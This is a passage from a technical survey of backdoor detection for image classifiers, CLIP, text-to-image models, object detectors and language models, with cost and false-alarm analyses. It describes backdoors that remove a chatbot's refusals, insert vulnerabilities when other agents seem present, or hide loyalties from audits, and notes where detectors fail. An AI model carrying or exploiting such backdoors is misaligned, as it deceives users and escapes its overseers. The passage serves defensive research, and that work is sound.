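If a trigger is fragile, the operator may be able to disable it without detecting it. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) planted a 3 × 3 trigger in the lower right corner of CIFAR-10 images. Moving it by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%. They then tried flipping the whole image left to right and applying ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and randomly pads it with black. The table shows the results for a VGG-19 network, with a shrinkage of four pixels.

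| Attack | ASR, unaltered | ASR, flipped | ASR, shrunk | Clean accuracy: unaltered, flipped, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 91.9%, 91.0%, 87.6% |
| Blend | 100% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 91.5%, 91.1%, 88.3% |
| Clean-label | 95.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% | 91.3%, 90.5%, 87.5% |

Flipping the input failed against the clean-label attack because the trigger was symmetric, so it looked the same when flipped. Shrinking the input by only two pixels was too weak, leaving an attack success rate of 23% for BadNets and 67% for the clean-label attack.

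An attacker can prepare for both alterations by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. With BadNets and Blend, this kept the ASR at 98.7% or higher under every alteration tested. When Li and colleagues printed triggered pictures and photographed them from near and far, the backdoor trained this way worked, but the ordinary one failed. A trigger meant for real cameras has to tolerate changes in position and size, so these defences are weakest against the backdoors that would be most practical in the physical world.

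### REFINE changes the labels as well as the image

A stronger alteration removes more triggers but also damages ordinary content. Chen, Shao and colleagues measured this trade-off with ShrinkPad and with BDMAE, which masks parts of an image and has a trained network fill them in. As they increased the padding or the masked share, both the ASR and the clean accuracy fell. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, ShrinkPad left BadNets with an ASR of 13% and reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 84.5%. BDMAE kept accuracy at 89.1% on a model with a Blend backdoor, but the ASR was still 85%.

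They trace the conflict to the fixed meaning of the model's labels. An altered cat must still look like a cat to the model, which limits how much the alteration can change. Their own method, REFINE, applies model reprogramming to remove that limit:

1. Draw a random list that gives every label a new meaning. The model's "dog" might now stand for cat.
2. Ask the original model to label a set of clean images, and treat its answers as correct.
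3. Train a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to rewrite each picture so that the model's answer, translated through the list, is correct.

The U-Net now has to turn a cat into an image that the model classifies as a dog, so it cannot leave the picture and its trigger unchanged. A second term in the loss keeps rewritten images of the same class similar to each other, which helps accuracy.

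On CIFAR-10, REFINE reduced the ASR of seven attacks to 1.7% or less and lowered clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. On 50 classes of ImageNet, the ASR was at most 2.7%. Accuracy there rose for only three of the seven attacks and fell by 4.5 points for one, although the paper says that it improved. When the researchers left out the new label meanings, the ASR stayed above 60% for six of the seven attacks.

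Part of that reduction follows from the way REFINE translates labels. Suppose the attacker's target is "ship" and the list translates "ship" into "frog". If a cat image with the trigger still makes the model answer "ship", the final label is "frog". This counts as a failed attack in the ASR, but the answer is still wrong. The share of triggered images that receive their true label would be a better measure, but the paper's result tables give only the ASR and clean accuracy.

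Training REFINE normally requires gradients from the suspect model, and therefore its weights, plus many unlabelled images from the same source as the training data. With a fifth of CIFAR-10, the ASR remained low at 2.2%, but accuracy dropped from 92.3% to 83.9%. For a query-only version, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the suspect model's confidence scores, fitted the U-Net to this copy, and then used the U-Net with the original model. The ASR stayed below 4%, and accuracy fell by two to four points.

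The seven original models had ASRs of 93% or more, but six of the copies had ASRs below 5%. Only the WaNet backdoor carried over. If an inspector had copied these models through queries and examined the copies' weights, most of the backdoors would not have been there to find.

REFINE defends against backdoors but does not report whether an image contains a trigger or the model has a backdoor. It processes every image in the same way. An operator could compare the model's answers with and without REFINE and treat a difference as a warning, but the answers would also differ on some clean images.

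### Must a model-level check come first?

Huang and colleagues advise using input-level tests only on models that have failed a model-level test. They base this advice on the AUROC of TeCo and SCALE-UP on backdoored and clean models.

| Trigger | TeCo: backdoored model | TeCo: clean model | SCALE-UP: backdoored model | SCALE-UP: clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8113 | 0.4509 | 0.7877 | 0.5103 |
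| Blend | 0.7259 | 0.3954 | 0.7694 | 0.4643 |
| WaNet | 0.9345 | 0.4406 | 0.7772 | 0.4246 |

The drop is expected because the trigger is only a small blemish to a clean model. A test of the model's reactions therefore has almost nothing to detect and should rank images almost at random. Missing a triggered image does no harm in this case, because the model will usually classify it correctly. Any harm would come from false alarms on clean images, and the AUROC does not show how many occur at a given threshold.

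If the operator sets the threshold using clean images on the model in service, as STRIP does, the false-alarm rate should stay near the chosen value whether or not the model has a backdoor. At a rate of 1%, the operator wrongly flags about 100 of every 10,000 clean images. A threshold carried over from other models doesn't ensure a rate near the chosen value. The F1 scores in the same comparison suggest that its thresholds suited clean models poorly. TeCo's F1 on the clean model in the BadNets test was 0.53. If half the images carried the trigger and the flags were random, that score would mean TeCo flagged about 55% of all images, which would make the service unusable.

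Fu and colleagues applied their five-part test to a clean MNIST model, and its accuracy fell from 98.95% to 95.86%, a loss of about three images in 100. That loss is within the range of false-alarm rates on their backdoored MNIST models (1% to 8%).

A reliable model-level test would still save money, because a model known to be clean doesn't need 100 extra queries per image. But if that test misses a backdoor, an operator who follows the recommended order will never run the input-level test that might have caught it, so running both is safer for a critical system.

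Another option is to judge the image without querying the suspect model. *Proactive Adversarial Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2024) adapts a clean copy of CLIP to recognise triggered images, whereas BDetCLIP queries the poisoned model. After training on five attacks and testing on a sixth, the detector averaged 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about 60% on triggers of only a few pixels. Such a detector works equally well whether the model in use is clean or backdoored, but it will also reject images whose triggers have no effect on that model.

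### Why a quiet test does not clear the model

An alarm on a single image is evidence that the model has a backdoor as well as that the image contains a trigger, since a clean model should rarely produce one. The absence of alarms is much weaker evidence that the model is clean, because a backdoored model behaves much like a clean one under these tests when it receives only clean images. A month without alarms may mean that the model is clean, that the attacker has not yet used the trigger, or that the test missed it. An inspector checking a model before deployment has no triggered images to test and would need the trigger to make them.

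Averaging an input-level score over a batch of images gives one number per model, which can be used to test the model. Huang and colleagues include STRIP and SCALE-UP among the baselines for BProm. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC averages 0.694 over eight attacks, compared with 1.000 for BProm. BProm's figure measures how well it ranks 30 clean and 30 backdoored models. The comparison is fair only if STRIP's scores were also combined to rank models, and even then STRIP's result depends on which images are in the batch.

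If a batch contains only clean images, its average entropy can only reflect side effects of the backdoor. Adding a few triggered images hardly changes the average. Suppose that 10 images in a batch of 1,000 carry the trigger and score zero. For the CIFAR-10 model whose clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the average falls to about 0.96. Random variation between batches of that size is also about 0.01, and the clean images of another CIFAR-10 model in the same study averaged 1.11. The lowest score in the batch is far more informative. For the first model, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001.

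## Do query-only tests work beyond image classifiers?

The detectors described so far depend on an image classifier's fixed list of classes. Trigger inversion, for example, runs a separate search for each class. Other models return a picture, a passage of text or a varying number of labelled boxes. Models that return pictures or text have no list of classes to search, and the inspector may not know what the harmful output would be.

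One response is to search for the harmful output. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes BAIT, a detector that does this for language models. BAIT tries each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary as the start of the attacker's text, then keeps adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability across a range of harmless prompts. If a backdoor always produces the same text, training links that text's tokens so strongly that the search can recover it without the trigger. BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models. However, it needs the model's output probabilities, and there is no fixed text for it to find if the harmful output depends on the user's request.

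Visual prompting does not transfer directly either. A model that accepts only text has no image to put a border around, and an object detector's boxes would need a new rule to turn them into labels. CLIP, which scores how well images and texts match, is the closest fit. Huang, Zhao and colleagues trained visual prompts for CLIP, but they were looking for backdoors in the prompts, and CLIP itself was clean. The studies that introduced BDetCLIP, BlackMirror and DistScan (backdoor detectors for CLIP, text-to-image models and object detectors, respectively) do not include BProm in their main comparisons, so they do not show whether it would work on such models.

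BDetCLIP, BlackMirror and the chatbot method BEAT evaluate one input at a time, while DistScan, output-to-input loops and audits by another language model evaluate the whole model.

### CLIP: accurate and scrambled descriptions

CLIP converts an image and a text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the photograph. An attacker can add training data that pairs images containing a trigger with captions that name the target class. After training, the trigger moves any image's embedding towards that of the target class's caption.

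Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, reason that a trigger is a meaningless pattern of pixels, so the embedding of a triggered image should respond little to the details of a description. For each class, GPT-4 writes several sentences about its appearance and behaviour. It also writes an unrelated sentence, about sunlight on a city street for example, which follows the class name in a scrambled caption. The score of an image x is

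Ω(x) = Σⱼ [ cos(V(x), Aⱼ) − cos(V(x), Sⱼ) ]

where V(x) is the image's embedding, Aⱼ is the average embedding of the accurate sentences for class j, and Sⱼ is the embedding of the scrambled caption. The sum covers every class because the operator does not know which one is right. Suppose there are three classes. A clean image might have similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 to the accurate descriptions and 0.22, 0.17 and 0.16 to the scrambled ones, for a score of 0.17. With a trigger, the figures might be 0.29, 0.18 and 0.17 against 0.27, 0.17 and 0.16, for a score of only 0.04. BDetCLIP flags images with low scores.

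The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet for three target classes, averaged over four attacks.

| Target class | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.421 | 0.716 | 0.945 | 0.964 |
| Banana | 0.459 | 0.743 | 0.890 | 0.946 |
| Basketball | 0.437 | 0.715 | 0.881 | 0.975 |

STRIP scored below its averages when the trigger was a faint picture blended over the image. Its AUROC on these triggers was between 0.11 and 0.27, so it usually rated triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. On an ordinary classifier, STRIP had caught every image with a trigger of this kind. TeCo came close to BDetCLIP and beat it on some blended triggers, but it took more than ten hours to check 50,000 images, compared with about three minutes for BDetCLIP.

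BDetCLIP did much worse against BadCLIP, an attack designed for this type of model, with an AUROC of 0.694 compared with 0.794 for STRIP. Its AUROC rose to 0.909 after the researchers partly repaired the model by further training, which requires access to the weights. The scrambled captions also have to be short. Raising the limit on the random sentence from 10 words to 30 lowered the AUROC on one blended attack from 0.887 to 0.644.

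The method needs the embeddings of images and texts, but not the weights of the encoders that produce them. A service that returned only the winning class would not be enough, but one that accepted the user's own captions and returned precise probabilities might be. This is because the logarithm of the ratio between two captions' probabilities is proportional to the difference between their similarities to the image. The operator could submit each image with one accurate and one scrambled caption per class, which would take 1,000 queries per image for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. When Niu and colleagues used one accurate sentence per class instead of five, the average AUROC fell only from 0.964 to 0.950.

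### Text-to-image models: changes that persist

A backdoor in a text-to-image model can replace one object with another, insert a patch, change the style or produce the same fixed picture every time. An earlier query-only detector, UFID, varies the user's prompt slightly and raises an alarm if the resulting images are very similar. This works when the backdoor always produces the same picture. But if the trigger only turns a dog into a cat, the poses and backgrounds vary as much as they do in clean images. Comparing the whole image with the prompt is also too coarse to catch the swap, because most of the image still matches.

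BlackMirror, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *BlackMirror*, looks for a specific departure from the prompt and checks whether it persists:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, lists the objects in the picture several times, and the method keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists.
2. Objects that appear in only one of the two sources are suspicious. Objects in both are safe.
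3. The method deletes some of the safe objects from the prompt at random and generates new images, five by default.
4. The vision-language model estimates the probability that each suspicious object is in each new image. The stability score is the average probability that an unexpected object is present, or that a missing one is absent.

Suppose the prompt asks for a dog with an umbrella on a bench, and the picture shows a cat with an umbrella on a bench beside a tree. The cat, the tree and the missing dog are all suspicious. The method removes the umbrella or the bench from the prompt and tries again. If the cat appears every time and the tree only twice, the cat is the likely sign of a backdoor.

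The prompt is flagged if its highest stability score exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.999. This is so strict that a prompt passes if four of the five images have a probability of 1 and the fifth has 0.99, because the average is 0.998. Checking for persistence is still essential, because without it BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts.

The researchers tested eight attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table shows the share of triggered prompts caught and the share of clean prompts flagged, with a range where an entry covers more than one attack.

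| Type of attack | BlackMirror: caught | BlackMirror: false alarms | UFID: caught | UFID: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replacement (four attacks) | 86–100% | 0–14% | 67–100% | 38–60% |
| Fixed picture (one) | 100% | 28% | 83% | 0% |
| Patch (one) | 96% | 16% | 84% | 60% |
| Style (two) | 96–100% | 20–28% | 65–88% | 60–68% |

BlackMirror is clearly better on everything except the fixed picture. The paper's text reports a false-alarm rate below 5% for it on object replacement, but the results table gives 14.29% and 10.34% for two of the four attacks. A rate of 10.34% matches 3 alarms in 29 prompts, so some of these figures may be based on few examples. Many of the false alarms probably come from objects that a scene normally includes. For example, a beach prompt that doesn't mention the sea can still produce it every time.

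BlackMirror needs only prompts and the images the suspect model generates from them. The probabilities come from the inspector's own vision-language model. BlackMirror assumes that the inspector knows the possible types of manipulation, because it runs separate checks for objects, patches and styles. It could also miss a trigger that is an ordinary object. If "umbrella" were the trigger and the model still drew one, the umbrella would count as safe, and deleting the word from the prompt would switch off the backdoor.

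### Chatbots: a request that should be refused

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors that remove this refusal. The trigger makes the model answer whatever harmful request comes with it, so there is no fixed harmful output to look for. The paper's method, BEAT, looks for the loss of refusal instead.

The operator keeps a harmful request, called the probe, that the model reliably refuses. When a user's prompt arrives, the operator appends it to the probe and queries the model. The model still refuses if the user's prompt has no trigger, even if that prompt is itself harmful, but a trigger makes the model much more likely to answer the probe.

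To measure the change from text alone, BEAT samples K answers to the probe and K answers to the combined prompt. It keeps the first few words of each (ten, for example), since refusals come at the start, and converts them to embeddings. The distance between the two sets is

D = min over F of Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ · d(Yᵢ, Y'ⱼ)

where d is one minus the cosine similarity. The weights fᵢⱼ match the answers in one set to those in the other, and the weights for each answer add up to 1/K. For example, let K be 3, with a distance of 0.1 between two refusals and 0.8 between a refusal and a compliant answer. If the user's prompt turns two of the three refusals into compliance, the best matching gives D = (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.57. If all three remain refusals, D is 0.1. BEAT flags the prompt when D exceeds a threshold.

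Yi and colleagues report that BEAT achieved an average AUROC above 0.996 across eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could only query. BEAT also detected jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals without any planted backdoor, with an average AUROC above 0.96. Detecting jailbreaks is useful to an operator, but it means that an alarm doesn't prove someone tampered with the model.

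*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) later tested BEAT on five model configurations, with much worse results. On four, BEAT performed no better than chance. On the fifth, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it caught only 2% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, whereas random flagging would catch 5%. The paper attributes this to small models that lack safety training. If a model answers the probe even without a trigger, the trigger has no refusal to remove. BEAT should also miss backdoors with other aims, such as getting the model to make negative remarks about a company, because they need not affect refusals.

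A language model that classifies text does have a fixed list of labels. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) proposes auditing such a classifier using the label and reasons it gives for one input. The audit uses clean examples to set a separate threshold for each label. However, checking reasons can produce many false alarms. According to Hasan and Hossain, an earlier method called Chain-of-Scrutiny, which compares a model's reasoning with its answer, caught 79% to 95% of triggered inputs but had a false-alarm rate of up to 60% on mathematical benchmarks.

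### Object detectors: boxes before suppression

An object detector first proposes many boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that in a clean model, the classes of the boxes before NMS occur in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. Planting a backdoor shifts these proportions, even on images without the trigger.

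Their method, DistScan, runs the detector on clean images, counts the classes of all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.0005, and computes

D = ½ KL(B ‖ M) + ½ KL(R ‖ M), with M = (B + R)/2

Here B is each class's share of the boxes, R is its share of the training data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q). Suppose the training data contains 60% people, 30% cars and 10% dogs. Boxes in the proportions 58%, 31% and 11% give D = 0.0002, while 40%, 30% and 30% give D = 0.036. DistScan flags a model when D exceeds a threshold, so it needs no trigger and no shadow models.

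Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on attacks that affect a whole scene by changing the class of every object, hiding every object or filling the picture with false ones. Across two datasets and two architectures (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN), its AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00. Its average accuracy was 97%, but this is optimistic because they chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the same models. The backdoors were extreme, since they kept only those that reduced a standard accuracy score from above 0.6 to below 0.05 when the trigger was present. On a further 360 models with other attacks and architectures, the mean AUROC was 0.87.

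For Faster R-CNN, accuracy depends heavily on the settings. On the COCO dataset, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 95% to 68%. On the VOC dataset, accuracy was 96% with cropped pictures of single objects and 68% with whole photographs.

DistScan doesn't use the weights, but it needs the intermediate boxes that the detector produces before NMS. A customer who receives only the final boxes cannot run it as published. The provider would have to return the earlier boxes, including those with almost no confidence, or the inspector would need the model file. Raising the confidence cut-off to 0.05 gives a rough indication of how much evidence might remain in more confident boxes. Accuracy was then 91% to 95% for YOLOv5 but only 71% to 79% for Faster R-CNN, and these boxes had still not gone through NMS.

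The inspector must also know how often each class occurs in the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that many public models come with these figures. An inspector who had to trust the attacker's figures would be in a weaker position.

### Language models: feeding outputs back as inputs

Hasan and Hossain test a language model by sending each of its replies back as the next prompt. They start with an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke" and repeat the process up to ten times. Each query is separate, with no memory of earlier steps. They hope the text will drift towards the data used for fine-tuning (further training on a specialised dataset), and eventually towards a trigger.

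In one study, researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of which contained backdoors in eleven categories. A request such as "show my login credentials" made the model output the name of an attack, which a keyword check could recognise. The researchers ran 20 starting prompts on each backdoored model and its clean version.

| Model | Backdoored: starting prompts that led to an alarm | Clean: starting prompts that led to an alarm |
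|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0, 3 billion parameters | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4, 15 billion | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Repeating the same prompt ten times succeeded for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. That prompt mentioned lost credentials, which is close to the most common trigger in the training data.

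The paper flags a model as backdoored if it raises even one alarm, and this rule detected five of the six backdoored models. If each prompt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent prompts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But false alarms add up in the same way, and the rule also flagged one of the six clean models, Llama-3.2. That model produced more alarms when clean than when backdoored, because it mentioned surveillance in innocent contexts.

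Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms. But the researchers worked this out after seeing the results, and detecting Granite-4.0 would have depended on a single chain that raised an alarm only at the fourth step.

The high share of poisoned data may explain much of the success. When the model's reply replaces a user's message, the model tends to generate what a user would write next, and 80% of the user messages in the fine-tuning data were triggers. In one chain that began with a question about Python, Mistral generated a request for database credentials at the eighth step and triggered its own backdoor at the ninth. Hasan and Hossain point out that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, a range they did not test.

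ICLScan tries to teach the suspect model a second backdoor through examples in the prompt. A model that already has a backdoor picks up the new one from a small minority of the examples, whereas a clean model follows the majority. ICLScan reportedly achieved nearly perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries, but the inspector must know the type of harmful output in advance.

### Audits by another language model

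Another language model can act as an auditor, reading the suspect model's outputs and looking for a hidden rule. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tries this on a model trained to insert vulnerabilities when its input suggests that it is working alongside other AI agents. In each run, the auditor received 36 unlabelled outputs from a range of conditions. When asked whether a hidden rule existed, it almost always answered yes, so that question was useless. When asked what the trigger was, it named the multi-agent setting in nine of ten runs on the backdoored model and in none of ten on a clean one.

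This result comes from only one backdoored model and one clean model. The sample was also balanced across conditions, so it presumably included outputs produced under the trigger. An inspector who had not thought to vary the number of agents would have had no such outputs to show the auditor. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested for hidden loyalties to a politician and found that detection stayed low even when the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

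### What access to the weights adds

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared methods for recovering the trigger when the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

The most successful search used only the models' outputs. It inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate in the position used in training. The results therefore show whether an inspector would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. Even with this help, the search took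 about 3.6 million prompts per model.

An inspector could sometimes find a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger phrase, because similar phrases may also activate it. In a Llama model trained to respond to phrases that refer to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%.

Other high-scoring tokens had nothing to do with the backdoor. In one Qwen safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first place meant little. To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues turned to the model's internals. They measured

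σ₁ = ‖ ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x ‖

where B is the strength of the relevant behaviour, such as refusal, in the model's internal activations, θ stands for weights in its later layers, and x is the input. The norm is large when small changes to the input strongly alter how those weights affect the behaviour. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. Keeping only candidates that reduced σ₁ to 80% or less of its usual value removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. No query returns this quantity, because it depends on both the activations and the weights.

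Having the weights did not make the search itself easier. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger found general-purpose jailbreaks and never recovered the planted trigger.

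## What does an inspection cost, and how many alarms would be false?

How much work an inspection takes depends on how often the inspector must repeat each step. An inspector trains shadow models once for each task, such as classifying CIFAR-10 images, and can reuse them on every suspect model for that task. The inspector must search for a prompt or a trigger again for each suspect model. Input-level tests such as STRIP and SCALE-UP require extra queries for every image the deployed model receives.

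In the table, "not reported" means that the paper states no figure, and a dash leaves the entry open.

| Method | Output needed | Clean data | Models trained | Queries | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BProm | Confidence vectors | 1% to 10% of the test set, plus a second dataset | 20 | Not reported | 4.8 hours of training (ResNet18) |
| MNTD | Confidence vectors | 2% of the training set | 4,096 | 10 per suspect | About 14 hours of training, then 2.6 milliseconds per suspect (MNIST) |
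| B3D | Confidence scores | A set of clean images | None | — | — |
| AEVA | Predicted label | 40 images per class | None, apart from those used to set the threshold | Not reported | Not reported |
| REStore | Logits, probabilities or predicted label | A set of clean images | None | — | — |
| DeBackdoor | Confidence scores | A small set of clean images | None | — | — |
| STRIP | Confidence scores | Images to overlay and to set the threshold | None | 100 per input | — |
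| SCALE-UP | Predicted label | None for the score itself | None | About 5 per input | — |

### Training shadow models once per task

Huang and colleagues timed BProm's training on a workstation with one RTX 4090 graphics card, using CIFAR-10 as the original task and STL-10 as the new one. The times are averages of five runs.

| Shadow models | Hours, ResNet18 | Hours, MobileNetV2 | AUROC against Blend on CIFAR-10 |
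|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.874 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 1.000 |

Each shadow model adds about 14 minutes for ResNet18 and 7 to 8 minutes for MobileNetV2. Increasing the number of shadow models from 10 to 20 clearly helped, but increasing it to 40 doubled the time with no measurable gain. The paper attributes these times to the shadow models and the meta-classifier, so they appear to exclude the search for the suspect model's prompt.

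For MNTD, Xu and colleagues trained small networks for MNIST digits on an older card, an RTX 2080. Each of the 4,096 shadow models took about 12 seconds to train and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds, so the total was 4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds, or about 14 hours. This excludes another 512 models they trained for validation, which would add 1.7 hours at the same speed.

The 14 hours are not comparable with BProm's 4.8 because the networks differ so much in size. If each of MNTD's 4,096 shadow models took as long as BProm's ResNet18 models, training would take about 983 hours, or 41 days. This estimate is somewhat high because BProm's time per model includes learning a prompt, but the gap would still be very large.

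Xu and colleagues also timed other detectors on the MNIST models. Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per suspect model, and a version of STRIP adapted to test whole models took 738.5 seconds. At those speeds, MNTD's total time, including training, falls below STRIP's after 67 suspect models and below Neural Cleanse's after 862. With only 256 shadow models, MNTD would overtake Neural Cleanse after about 56 suspect models, but its detection would be somewhat less accurate.

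However, suspects can share a set of shadow models only if they perform the same task. A marketplace with 50 digit classifiers needs just one set, but a marketplace with one model for each of 50 tasks needs 50 sets, so the "one-off" training has to be repeated for every suspect.

### Queries for each suspect

The BProm paper does not count the queries needed to find the suspect model's prompt. As an illustration, suppose the search draws 20 candidate prompts per round, runs for 100 rounds and tests each candidate on 500 images:

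20 × 100 × 500 = 1,000,000 queries

None of these settings comes from the paper. The true number of queries could be higher, since 100 rounds may be too few for a prompt with more than a thousand adjustable values. It could also be much lower. Chen describes an experiment that adapted commercial image services for about 20 US dollars, which suggests that some prompts need far fewer queries.

MNTD needs ten queries, so the better choice between it and BProm depends on what a query costs. Popovic and colleagues point out that a supplier may provide a model either as an online service or as a program that the customer can run but not inspect. If a graphics card costs 0.50 dollars an hour, MNTD costs about 489 dollars more to set up, based on the figures above of 983 hours of training for MNTD and 4.8 hours for BProm.

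- If an online service charges 1 dollar per 1,000 images, BProm's million queries cost 1,000 dollars per suspect and MNTD's ten cost 1 cent. MNTD is cheaper from the first suspect onwards.
- If the inspector can run the program locally at 10,000 images per second, a million queries take 100 seconds and cost about 1.4 cents. BProm stays cheaper until the inspector has checked some 35,000 models for the same task.

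These prices and speeds are invented, but the contrast does not depend much on their exact values. BProm suits an inspector who has free queries and few suspect models per task, while MNTD suits one who pays for queries or checks many similar models.

Methods that search for a trigger avoid the training but need many queries. Guo and colleagues give no total for AEVA, but their settings imply at least 720,000 queries for a ten-class model. The inspection needs 3,600 perturbations, 360 for each candidate class, and each gradient estimate takes 200 queries. This minimum assumes one estimate per perturbation, and the search normally needs several.

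The number of perturbations grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so an inspection needs about 1.6 million perturbations and at least 318 million queries. The inspector can avoid most of these queries by using images from fewer classes. Guo and colleagues found that AEVA still caught most backdoored Tiny-ImageNet models with images from only eight classes, which would cut the minimum to about 13 million queries. AEVA missed more backdoors this way, but false alarms did not increase, because using fewer source classes lowered the anomaly scores.

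Dong and colleagues' method, B3D, and DeBackdoor also repeat their searches for every class. DeBackdoor runs 10,000 steps with 32 images per step, so trying one template on a ten-class model takes 3.2 million queries. Its pseudocode rescores the current trigger at every step, which would double the number, but an inspector could store the score if the batch of images stays the same. For WaNet, the search covers four grid sizes, which quadruples the number. Checking all 1,806 pairs of source and target classes in a traffic-sign model for an all-to-all backdoor would take about 578 million queries per template.

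### Queries for each input

Input-level tests use few queries per image compared with these figures, but the total grows with each image tested. A million queries would cover 10,000 images with STRIP or 200,000 with SCALE-UP, and a busy service receives that many quickly. Xu and colleagues give this continuing need for queries as a reason to prefer model-level detection.

Operators can also use fewer queries per image. When Huang and colleagues compared STRIP with BProm, they overlaid 10 images instead of the 100 in STRIP's original main tests. This takes a tenth of the queries, but averaging over fewer blends gives a noisier score, which may explain part of STRIP's weak results in that comparison.

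### Rate limits and missing scores

A service can make an inspection impractical by limiting the query rate, even if it charges little. At ten queries per second, MNTD would take one second, the illustrative million queries for BProm would take 28 hours, and AEVA's minimum number of queries for Tiny-ImageNet would take just over a year.

An inspector's queries may also look like an attack. AEVA sends batches of 200 slightly different copies of one image, as an attacker might when searching for an adversarial example. Guo and colleagues cite research on detecting such attacks from a user's past queries. A provider that blocks suspicious accounts could therefore block an honest inspector, unless the two had agreed on the inspection beforehand.

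BProm, MNTD, B3D, DeBackdoor and STRIP, as published, do not work on a service that returns only labels. Rounded scores cause less trouble. Suppose one candidate prompt gives the correct class an average probability of 0.312 and another gives it 0.314. On a single image, rounding to two decimals may hide the difference, but over 500 images some of the rounded scores will differ, so the inspector can still partly recover the ranking. The inspector needs to replace probabilities rounded to zero with a small positive value, because the logarithm in the loss would otherwise be infinite. For MNTD, the inspector could round the shadow models' outputs in the same way before training the final meta-classifier.

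### Most alarms can be false even when the test is good

A detector's false alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1% of the models on a market have a backdoor, and that a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the test flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are correct is

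90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

A model that passes is much less likely to have a backdoor than it was before the test, since only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged models have one. But anyone who rejects every flagged model will reject more than five clean models for each one with a backdoor. Trying to remove the supposed backdoor instead can substantially reduce a clean model's accuracy, as Xu and colleagues note.

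The 1% share of backdoored models is an assumption. Xu and colleagues say only that most models from suppliers are clean, but they test MNTD on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, as Huang and colleagues do with BProm. With equal numbers, 94.7% of the alarms from the test in the example would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.92. With 1% backdoored models, its F1 would be 0.26.

The AUROC would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on the ratio of clean to backdoored models, which is 99 to 1 in the market. It also averages over all possible cut-offs, including ones that produce too many false alarms to be useful. For example, suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.97, close to MNTD's average. A cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of clean models then catches about 85% of backdoored ones, and 15% of the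 alarms are correct. A cut-off that flags only 1% of clean models raises the share of correct alarms to 39% but misses more than a third of the backdoored models.

Guo and colleagues report AEVA's accuracy on clean models separately, so we can use measured rates to calculate what share of its alarms would be correct. The last three columns of the table show this share if 1%, 10% or 50% of the suspect models had a backdoor.

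| Dataset | Clean models wrongly flagged | Correct alarms at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
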